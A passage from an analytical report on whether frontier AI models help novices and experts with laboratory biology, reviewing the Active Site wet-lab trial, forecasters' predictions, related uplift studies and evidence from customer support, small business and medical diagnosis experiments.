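Counting only completed tasks would not distinguish people who failed at the last step from people who never began, so Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting materials and requesting the correct ones. Each step except the last one in molecular cloning was reached by a larger share of the model group than of the comparison group. The nonprofit Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the count as 16 out of 17 steps, with the same exception. The estimated probability that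 models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

This is the best evidence in the trial that models helped, but it is weaker than 21 out of 22 sounds. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so a group in which more people start will tend to stay ahead at later steps. The count also depends on which steps are included. Hong and colleagues had pre-registered a milestone for each task, but the 22 steps leave out the one for virus production, which 13.2% of the group without models and 13.0% of the group with them reached. The model group was ahead on the milestones for the other three tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

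People with models also worked faster at some tasks. They succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. At pipetting, they typically needed five attempts instead of eight. Even this introductory task took a lot of practice, and on the second day Hong and colleagues had to relax the standard for moving on from it because so few people were meeting it.

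In molecular cloning, people with models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. Models seem to have helped them decide faster without making their decisions more likely to be right. The transcripts, discussed in the next section, help explain why.

### What forecasters expected

The forecasts for the trial are a rough test of how people interpret benchmark scores. In August 2025, while the trial was under way, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and collects predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of novices in each of the trial's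 groups would complete all three core tasks. The table compares their median forecasts with the trial's plan and result.

| | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters were wrong mainly about the group with models. Five of the 76 people in the internet group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 14% for that group's true success rate, so the median forecast of 12% may have been right. The interval for the model group is about 2% to 13%. The overall forecast of 27% is far above that range, and the superforecasters' 16% is also above it.

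The virologists' absolute forecasts were the furthest from the result, mostly because they expected far too much of novices. They predicted that 30% would succeed without any model, an error that cannot have come from reading benchmark scores. After years of doing this work, they may have found it hard to remember how difficult it was at first. They expected models to help less, in relative terms, than the other forecasters did, and their ratio of 1.3 is almost the same as the post hoc estimate for the core tasks. Their median is not very precise because there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant.

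The doubling that the other forecasters expected more likely reflects benchmark scores. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, makes that connection in a commentary for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. He argues that the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone. But Parry and colleagues don't report the forecasters' reasons, so benchmark scores are only a plausible explanation.

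Another possibility is that the forecasters pictured an easier trial. Parry and colleagues describe the question the forecasters were asked, but not what else they were told. Someone who imagined novices following a printed protocol would expect more of them to succeed than someone who knew they would receive only a goal and an inventory. This could explain high forecasts for both groups, but it would not by itself explain why forecasters expected models to double the success rate.

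Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered a second survey after seeing the results and one another's predictions. They now expected 7% of people with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters agreed surprisingly closely, given how little can be learned from a trial with four successes. If the true rate were 7%, anywhere from one to ten people in a group of 77 might succeed by chance.

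The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among those who answered both surveys, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with models and 5% without, they gave a higher median estimate of 0.7%.

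### Other hands-on studies

Hong and colleagues describe earlier hands-on studies of novices as rare and either very small or very short. They cite a pilot by Anthropic and another from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes the Los Alamos pilot, which asked ten employees with no wet lab experience to carry out a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

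On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had completed all three days. The researchers then tested the samples and confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without it, so one person in each group had completed every step without producing anything the test could detect.

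Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to write another prompt, so the figures do not show what these novices could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and consider their observations at least as useful as the success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. A novice can easily notice such an error, but noticing it does little to help them work out how to use the machine. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, though participants then complained that its long replies slowed them down.

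The Los Alamos task was probably too easy to show much about the model, since most people without it eventually finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that hardly anyone in the comparison group can complete. The Active Site trial met that condition, but hardly anyone with a model succeeded either. When that happens, researchers need many more participants or a way to measure partial progress.

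The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports more encouraging results but gives no numbers for them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when they have access to a model. This is not evidence of uplift without a success rate for comparable people who had only the internet. The one comparison AISI quantifies is about writing protocols rather than carrying them out. Access to models multiplied the odds of writing a feasible protocol by 4.7.

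AISI also found that novices who interacted with the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not significantly predict success at cell culture. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of additional use, but the interval of 0.71 to 2.73 is too wide to contradict AISI's finding. Neither result shows that using a model more causes success, because people have more to ask about both when their experiments are going well and when they are in trouble.

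By early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices with models released that year, so the laboratory evidence concerns models more than a year old, while benchmark scores are available for the latest ones. Cost is only part of the reason. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with Righetti's estimates of $0.4 million for developing the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. It also took four people more than a year of full-time work, and by Righetti's count, companies launched four new leading models while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year with several models at once, and checking how well benchmarks predict the results.

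## Why the laboratory trial found so little benefit

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few people in either group completed the core sequence, and access to models did not raise that number. A skill that all the novices lacked could explain why so few succeeded. It would also explain why access to models did not help more people succeed, but only if models were no better at supplying that skill than the search engines and videos that both groups had.

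There are four main explanations, each of which predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Novices lacked tacit knowledge | Models help people choose materials and plan, but not work at the bench |
| Models gave wrong advice that novices did not notice | Novices carry out unworkable plans, and models help least where their advice is worst |
| Novices failed to draw out what the models knew | People who use models more, or more skilfully, succeed more often |
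| The trial was too small or too hard | Models help with early steps and easier tasks, but too few people finish for a gain to show |

Several of these could be true at once, and people may have failed at different tasks for different reasons.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera argues that finding instructions is not the hard part of laboratory work. Instructions for most techniques have been public for decades, and biologists learn the rest by apprenticeship, as plumbers and surgeons do. A written method may say to handle a sample gently, but how gently depends on the sample, its volume and the tool. Experienced researchers adjust their thumb pressure by feel, and they may smell that a culture is contaminated before anything looks wrong under the microscope. A novice who follows the same instructions will ruin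 samples and may not find out why for weeks.

Olvera's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included microbiologists. The cult sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Olvera attributes the failure to a lack of experience with the specific steps. But because the team had trained specialists, the case is weak evidence about the basic skills that novices lack. It also doesn't show that the missing knowledge was impossible to write down.

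Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue the opposite in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for SecureBio. They draw on the roughly 60 years of laboratory experience that they and their co-authors say they have between them. They object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that take very different amounts of time to learn.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
|---|---|
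| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These times are experienced scientists' estimates, not measurements. To show that basic skills are within ordinary people's reach, Jia and colleagues point out that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. But most of those people presumably had teachers, whom Olvera considers essential. The trial's participants had none, so their results are better evidence of whether people can learn basic skills without teachers.

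Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire and often requires a mentor. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which tasks need expert judgement and which need only practice.

### What text, pictures and video can convey

Tacit knowledge in a laboratory includes physical skills such as keeping a steady hand, visual judgements such as telling healthy cells from dying ones, and unwritten rules that experts follow but seldom state.

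Text is probably worst at conveying physical skill. Olvera's example is pipetting, which students sometimes attempt more than 50 times before it works. In the trial, about four in five people in each group eventually met a standard that allowed errors of no more than 5%. Half of the internet group had met it after about three days and half of the model group after about two, although nobody had shown them how. That is faster than the weeks Jia and colleagues allow for learning without supervision. However, participants were measuring a dye solution, and Olvera is mainly concerned about fragile samples that a slight mistake can destroy. Participants could also have their accuracy measured and try again, which may have taught them more than any description.

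Cell culture requires visual judgement as well as clean technique, and more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate as much higher than anticipated, although the trial's own simulations had predicted it almost exactly. As they argue, the result does count against the assumption that people need a mentor to learn these skills. Differences in biology experience did not predict success at cell culture, but scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test was associated with nearly double the odds. Nobody in the trial had much laboratory experience, so this does not show that experience is unimportant.

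Both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to hold a tube. People in the model group named it more often than any single model, but they could choose among models from three companies, so a preference for models in general would have been split among several names. In the internet group, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.62 times as high for each additional standard deviation of YouTube searches (interval 0.99 to 2.67), though more diligent participants may simply have searched more. In the model group, the odds ratio was 1.08, but its interval of 0.52 to 2.30 is too wide to show whether videos mattered less there.

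Unwritten rules should suit a language model best, because they only need to be put into words, which experts often cannot do themselves. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do this. They gave GPT-4o written conversations in which tutors and expert teachers responded to children's mistakes in mathematics, and asked it to work out the steps the experts followed. People with no experience of tutoring mathematics then wrote replies to similar mistakes. Those given the model's guidance scored closer to the experts than those given guidance drawn from interviews with expert tutors.

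That experiment had between 85 and 99 people in each of its five groups, and it is good evidence that models can find rules that experts fail to state. But unlike bench work, written tutoring leaves a full record of what the expert did. A model can pass on a bench trick from a forum post, but it has no text from which to learn a habit that nobody has described.

The results suggest that missing tacit knowledge was not the main reason models did not help. If it were, models should have helped more with choosing materials than with work at the bench. But the clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, and there was none in molecular cloning, which starts with a choice of materials that people can make entirely at a computer. When Hong and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that participants had obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled to get correct materials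 and DNA sequences for cloning. Active Site also describes the models as having modestly helped with tasks that involve tacit knowledge. The gain in cell culture is itself uncertain, so this pattern is only suggestive.

### Unworkable plans in the cloning task

For the cloning task, participants received the sequences of 17 pieces of DNA and of the two products they had to make. They had to work out which pieces to join and by what method. That choice doesn't require manual skill, and a model with the right information should be able to make it.

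Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people in the model group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 then made both products, so bench work looked like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, found that the 56 included many people who had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. The laboratory notebooks showed that many then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reclassified people by what they used in their last attempt.

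| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made both products | 12 |

The success rate at the hands-on step is therefore 12 out of 29 (41%), not 12 out of 56 (21%). With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

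Of the other 65 people, 17 never requested materials, 31 ended with a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but still failed. Some of the 17 who requested nothing had probably left the trial. Unworkable plans account for almost half of the failures.

The 41% could be too high or too low as an estimate of what the whole group could have done with a good plan. Rodriguez and colleagues call it an upper figure because people who used the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway. Those who chose correctly may also have been more careful. But the figure could be too low because someone who found the right plan only in the final week may have had just one chance to carry it out.

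The 31 people with unworkable plans were still using them when they gave up or ran out of time. They could find out within a day that an attempt had failed by sending their products for sequencing, but finding out why was harder. A novice who joins the wrong pieces and gets nothing may blame the pipetting and repeat the same plan more carefully.

Both research teams found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice on this task, which probably contributed to many of the 31 failures. Some participants may instead have ignored good advice or never asked a model, so a wrong choice alone does not prove that a model recommended it.

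These figures cover only the model group, and a comparison requires the same count for the internet group. If half of the people in the internet group who requested materials also ended with unworkable plans, the models were no worse than a search engine. If only a quarter did, the models probably misled people. Hong and colleagues reported similar rates of correct requests for the two groups, but those rates rely on the original, looser classification, so they do not settle this question.

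Bad plans may have lowered the model group's success rate. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 would have made both products. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone was as capable at the bench as the 29 who had a workable plan.

SecureBio has a stake in how people interpret the trial. It makes VCT, one of the benchmarks Hong and colleagues used to select the models, and Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe building evaluation tools as a central focus of its AI team. Some of the reanalysis goes against that interest, because it shows that models chosen partly for their VCT scores gave poor advice. Staff from SecureBio and RAND also helped design and run the trial, so they knew the study well but were not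 independent of it.

### Whether newer models plan better

Rodriguez and colleagues claim that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the trial's models made, and that they handle low-quality prompts much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. If they are right, the trial's result for cloning is already out of date. But their claim concerns only the models' advice, and better advice helps only people who follow it and can carry it out.

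Current models still cannot plan reliably, however. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the laboratory software company Benchling, gave eight AI systems 50 cloning tasks based on real laboratory notebooks. Each task specified a product and the available materials, and the system had to write a complete plan, which a simulator then carried out. GPT-6 Astra did best, but only 27% of its plans worked. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 19%.

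These results do not contradict the claim by Rodriguez and colleagues, because the tasks that produced them are probably much harder than the one in the trial. Sivakumar and colleagues built their tasks around complications such as incompatible materials, while Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified cloning for their participants. A model could easily have mastered the trial's task and still fail most of the harder ones.

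These failures are relevant to novices because much of each plan could be right. The systems often identified the correct changes but combined incompatible materials and steps. In a separate set of tasks, they had to decide what to build to answer a scientific question. In one of these tasks, 38 of the 39 submitted designs included four correctly built pieces of DNA, but none included a fifth that the experiment needed as a control. A novice who checked each piece in such a design would find no errors.

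When GPT-6 Astra had ten attempts at each of the 50 planning tasks, it produced at least one working plan for 36 of them, or 72%. The working plans could be identified with the simulator. A novice without a simulator would have to test the plans in the laboratory, where each attempt takes days, and so would miss most of the gain from 27% to 72%.

### Whether novices drew out what the models knew

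People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used models more than any single website. Their use over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text). About 40% never uploaded an image, so they may have missed useful help that depended on a picture of their cells. The 40% figure is probably somewhat too high because it covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. Hong and colleagues could not export files from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use.

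Heavier and more experienced users of the models did not clearly do better, as they should have if poor use were the main problem. For each standard deviation of additional images, the odds of success at cell culture were 0.95 times as high (interval 0.59 to 1.52). For self-reported experience with models before the trial, the ratio was 0.78 (interval 0.46 to 1.31). Heavier use in general did not significantly predict success either.

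This is weak evidence against the explanation. Quantity is a poor measure of skill, since a person who asks one precise question may send fewer prompts than someone who is lost. Hong and colleagues also ran these tests only on cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. Participants had little trouble getting instructions for cell culture. Skilful questions would have mattered more in cloning, one of the later tasks, where participants had to give the model the right sequences and a clear account of the goal.

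Hong and colleagues suggest that the lack of a link between model use and success may mean people need more prompting expertise than the four-hour course gave them. The same data would also arise if the models had little more to offer on this task. Comparing people with different amounts of training could distinguish these explanations, but everyone in the trial took the same course.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while the internet group, which had no models, grew more confident that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the limits of the models rather than the difficulty of the tasks. Part of it may be ordinary disappointment, because the internet group never had to test its expectations by using a model.

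The loss of confidence also suggests that many participants learned the models' advice was unreliable. But they could distrust the models in general and still not know which advice to reject.

### Which explanations the evidence separates

Wrong advice about cloning cannot by itself explain the main result, because only 14 people in the model group and nine in the internet group succeeded at virus production. The researchers supplied the DNA for that task, so mistakes in cloning could not affect it. Even if everyone had cloned perfectly, at most 14 and nine people could have completed the core sequence. Both numbers are far below what the trial's planners had expected, and the difference between them is too small for the trial to have detected. This calculation does not count the extra time for virus production that people would have had if good advice had helped them finish cloning early.

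Participants had especially little time for virus production because they first had to succeed at cell culture. Half of the model group had done so after about 31 of the roughly 53 days. The internet group took about 45 days to reach the same point, which left many of its members with a week or less. Active Site names the short timetable as one likely reason for the low success rates, along with the difficulty of the tasks and the participants' inexperience. In a longer trial, the model group's earlier success at cell culture might have led to more success at virus production, or the internet group might have caught up.

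The trial was small enough that a modest gain could have gone unnoticed, but its size does not explain why 31 people ended with unworkable plans. A lack of manual skill cannot be the only explanation for the cloning result either, because those 31 people's experiments would have failed however skillfully they carried them out.

The evidence does not show whether wrong advice came from the models' limits or from badly framed questions. A model may recommend the wrong pieces because it cannot analyse the sequences, or because the participant left out half the information. One test would be to give the same mid-2025 models a complete, expertly worded version of the cloning problem. If they solved it, the participants' questions were the main problem; otherwise, better questions would not have helped. The claim that these models were especially sensitive to low-quality prompts suggests that both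 causes played a part.

It is also unclear why 17 people failed with the right pieces and the right method. They may have lacked manual skill, misjudged what they saw, followed bad advice about a later step or run out of time. A trial that gave novices a correct plan from the start would show how many fail at the bench for reasons unrelated to planning.

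## Whether experts gain more than novices

Hong and colleagues suggest that the novices in their trial may have gained little because they could not recognise wrong advice or ask good follow-up questions. If so, trained biologists should get more out of the same models. The trial included none, so the evidence has to come from other studies, most of them outside biology.

Those studies seem to contradict one another, partly because "gaining more" can mean either improving most with a model or performing best once everyone has one. In this invented example, novices and experts each attempt 100 problems.

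| | Solved without a model | Solved with a model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10 | 30 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Experts | 60 | 75 | 15 | 1.25 |

The novices improve more, but the experts still solve two and a half times as many problems. If a project requires solving at least 70 of the 100 problems, the model makes the project possible for the experts, but the novices still solve far too few.

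Whether experts or novices gain more can also depend on the measure. The model eliminates 20 of the novices' 90 failures (22%) and 15 of the experts' 40 (38%), so the experts gain more when improvement is measured as the share of failures eliminated.

Novices have more room to improve, since someone who already solves 95 of 100 problems can gain five at most. Novices can therefore gain more even if expertise helps people use a model. An expert may get better answers from the model and judge them better, yet gain less because they already knew most of the answers.

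### Customer support, where weaker workers improved most

The best-known evidence that less skilled people gain most comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer support agents at a software company. The company introduced an assistant, built on one of OpenAI's models, that followed each chat and suggested replies. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour.

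The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth did not become more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, compared with eight to ten months for agents without it.

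Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had little to learn from it. Agents seem to have retained some of what they learned, because they remained more productive than before even when the software was down.

Managers decided which agents got the assistant first, so this was not a randomised trial, although a small randomised pilot gave similar results. Another possible problem is regression to the mean, in which people classed as weak after a bad month tend to do better the next month anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no strong sign of it.

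A randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba supports the main result. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 2,895 support agents who were given an AI assistant with 3,045 who were not. At the start of each chat, the assistant drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The researchers divided the agents into fifths by their earlier customer ratings, which were on a one-to-five scale.

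| Agents with the assistant | Average rating before | Average rating after | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Strongest fifth | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

The last column compares agents who had the assistant with similar agents who did not, so regression to the mean cannot explain the result. The weakest agents improved most, and the gap between the weakest and strongest fifths shrank from 1.82 points to 0.87, but the order of the five groups stayed the same.

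The weakest agents mainly gained a better rating. Customers of the lower four fifths of agents were as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, while the share who came back to the strongest fifth rose by 0.9 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues found signs that the assistant had disrupted the strongest agents' routine of handling several chats at once. When these agents used it, they spent more time away from each chat and replied more slowly in the chat's later stages. If this disruption explains the decline, it is little evidence about whether experts in other fields would do worse with a model, since a biologist, for example, rarely deals with several customers at once.

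The experiment also provides a rare comparison of how well stronger and weaker agents pick out a model's errors. The strongest agents adopted 19.7% of suggestions whose diagnosis matched the one on record at the end of the chat, and 15.5% of those whose diagnosis did not. The weakest agents adopted 40.4% and 37.0%. The strongest were much more sceptical overall, but the gap between matching and mismatched suggestions was similar for both groups (4.2 and 3.4 points), so Ni and colleagues see no evidence that the strongest were better at detecting errors. In relative terms, the strongest agents were 27% more likely to adopt a matching suggestion than a mismatched one, and the weakest only 9%, so the strongest may have had a modest advantage. The measure is also crude, because a suggestion can name the right problem and propose a poor solution.

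Both assistants are now old. The software company ran its pilot in 2020, and the assistant in the Alibaba paper probably dates from around 2023 or early 2024, like the paper's figures about the company. Merali's experiment with translators, who also handle a steady flow of similar tasks, found larger gains among the less skilled too.

### Kenyan businesses, where stronger owners pulled ahead

Running a small business is less repetitive than answering support requests. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a field experiment in Kenya that gave business owners an assistant based on GPT-4. Overall, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on revenue and profit. But it made businesses that had been doing badly perform nearly 10% worse, and it may have improved the results of those that had been doing well by more than 15%.

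According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, the 640 participants ran businesses such as farms, restaurants and clothing shops. Half could consult the assistant through WhatsApp, and the other half received print-style training guides with fixed content. The researchers surveyed both groups about revenue and profit over about two and a half months.

In this experiment, the stronger owners did better on both measures. If a weak business earned 100 and a strong one 200, changes of −10% and +15% would leave them with 90 and 230, widening the gap from 100 to 140.

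The weaker and stronger owners asked similar kinds of questions and received broadly similar advice, but they followed different parts of it. The weaker owners were more likely to act on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, which can raise costs or reduce revenue without solving the underlying problem. The stronger owners tended to choose suggestions that fitted their own business. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, conclude that the weaker owners lacked the judgement to filter the advice.

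The evidence fits that conclusion, but it could also have another explanation. The researchers sorted owners by how well their businesses were doing, which depends on location, savings and luck as well as skill. A busy shop may survive a mistaken price cut that would seriously harm a shop that barely covers its rent. Owners with more money may also have been able to afford the better suggestions. To isolate the effect of judgement, the researchers would have to compare skilled and unskilled owners of similar businesses.

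Even so, the experiment is the clearest evidence that people can ask equally good questions, receive equally good answers and still get very different results. It also shows that people with access to a model can do worse than people with simple written guides, an effect that scoring answers as right or wrong cannot measure.

Many programmers think models are more useful to people who know their subject. In *LLMs Reward Expertise*, Goedecke (2026) argues that knowledge of the subject is the most important skill in prompting. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao's conversation with ChatGPT about a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture, a problem in algebra. Tao wrote short messages, pushed back when a reply looked more complicated than he had hoped, and almost never followed the model's suggested next steps. Goedecke, a software engineer, believes he could not have got as far even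 with unlimited use of the model.

He is probably right, but the example is about who performs best with a model, not who improves most. Tao could have made a lot of progress without ChatGPT. An amateur who learned only the outline of the counterexample from it might have gained more.

### Physicians who did not pass on the model's ability

If expertise were enough to get the most out of a model, doctors should do well with one that is good at diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by randomly assigning 50 physicians, 26 fully qualified and 24 still in specialist training, to work through written cases with their usual reference sources, either alone or with GPT-4. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases.

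According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to +8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, which was 16 points above the physicians without it after adjustment.

The physicians therefore gained about an eighth of the model's lead. This estimate is rough, because the interval for the model's 16-point lead runs from 2 to 30 points. By contrast, the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues gained all of the average model's lead on the pathogen test. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results don't support the idea that people use more of a model's ability as they become more expert.

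Goh and colleagues suggested that the gain may have been small because the physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that the trial did not test any of these explanations. GPT-4 did not clearly save the physicians time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives averages of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

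Experts can usually spot more errors than novices, but they also have stronger opinions. A physician who overrules the model whenever the two disagree will score about the same as one without it, however good the model is.

The trial is mainly of historical interest as a measure of what doctors can do with AI, since GPT-4 is several generations old and many doctors had little practice with such tools in 2024. It is still a good counterexample to the assumption that only novices fail to benefit from a capable model. However, the trial included no novices, so it cannot show whether they would have gained more or less on the same cases.

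### What separates the cases

The studies differ in the kind of task and in how soon a bad choice becomes apparent. The last two columns of this table are rough judgements.

| Setting | Who improved most | Kind of task | When a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Weaker and newer agents | Frequent requests, mostly with known solutions | Often during the same chat |
| Kenyan businesses | Stronger owners | Open-ended decisions | After weeks or months |
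| Physicians' written cases | Nobody clearly | Complex diagnosis | Not during the trial |

In routine work, a good answer for one person is usually good for the next, so a model can pass on what the best workers do. A business owner, by contrast, needs advice that fits a particular shop, and has to know the shop well enough to recognise which advice fits. Routine work is not necessarily easy, though. In customer support, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest gains on relatively rare problems, perhaps because agents already knew how to handle the common ones.

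Quick feedback limits the damage from bad advice. If a suggested reply misses the point, the customer will probably complain within minutes, and the agent can try something else. A business owner who cuts prices on bad advice may need a month to learn that this was a mistake, and even then may blame a slow season.

What information a tool can access seems to matter more than whether a company built it for the task. The Kenyan assistant was also custom-made, but it relied on owners to describe their problems. The customer support assistants could read the conversation, so even a new agent did not have to work out what to ask or which details to include, as a novice using an ordinary chatbot must do alone.

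People in all of these cases could choose which advice to follow, so that freedom alone cannot explain the difference between them. The cases differed in how much depended on choosing well. In the software company, agents used only 38% of the suggestions on average, and those who followed them most closely at first gained nearly 25% in productivity, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. Accepting more suggestions was associated with better results there, whereas in Kenya the results depended on which suggestions an owner accepted.

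These comparisons rest on a few studies that also differ in country, model and outcome, so they suggest an explanation but don't establish it. If the same explanation holds in a laboratory, models should help novices most with standard procedures whose failures are easy to see, and least with choices specific to one experiment. The Active Site trial fits this pattern only loosely. Its clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, but people with models also got somewhat further in molecular cloning, though slightly fewer of them finished it than people without models.

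### Trials with trained biologists

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Some people in each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered written questions about planning a biological threat, and graders scored the answers out of ten. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points among the biologists and 0.41 among the students.

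So the biologists gained two to three and a half times as much, the opposite of the pattern in customer support. But these gains were not statistically significant, and with only about 25 people in each of the four groups, the biologists' larger gain could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's successors are also far more capable.

Anthropic's later trials show larger gains among experts. In the virology trial of Opus 4.5, whose participants had doctorates, those with the model did 1.97 times as well as those without it. In a trial reported in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more recent model, trained biologists with models averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, a ratio of about 1.7. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

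These results show that current models can still help people who know the field, at least with written plans. They cannot show whether experts gain more than novices, because no novices did the same tasks. Comparing the ratios with those from novice trials would be misleading, because people who start at 0.37 can at most multiply their score by 2.7. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues started at about 5%, so they could in principle have improved twentyfold.

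A biology degree may also give little protection against errors outside one's speciality. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of a hazard they had not studied, so they were closer to novices on that question than their qualifications suggest. Those with models did slightly worse than those without, though the difference was not significant, and the models' false statements misled some of them.

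All these trials involved written work, and no published trial appears to have measured how much models help trained biologists with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues contrast their result with recent demonstrations in which trained researchers worked faster with AI systems, and suggest that expertise may explain the difference. The comparison is weak evidence because those researchers used different tools for different tasks, often in their own projects.

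Hong and colleagues checked whether models helped participants with more biology experience more than those with less. They found no significant difference (P = 0.27), but this cannot settle whether experts would gain more, because everyone in the trial was a novice. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% of participants scored ten or less.

It also covered only cell culture, where usable instructions were easy to get and an experienced person had less bad advice to catch. In molecular cloning, where the models often recommended the wrong materials, expertise might have mattered much more.

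The analysis had little statistical power even for the comparison it made. Splitting a trial into two equal groups and comparing the model's effect in each doubles the margin of error, and offsetting that takes four times as many participants. To estimate the difference between more and less experienced people as precisely as the Active Site trial estimated the overall effect, researchers would need about 600 participants, half of them trained biologists if the aim is to learn about experts.

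## How test designs try to include the novice

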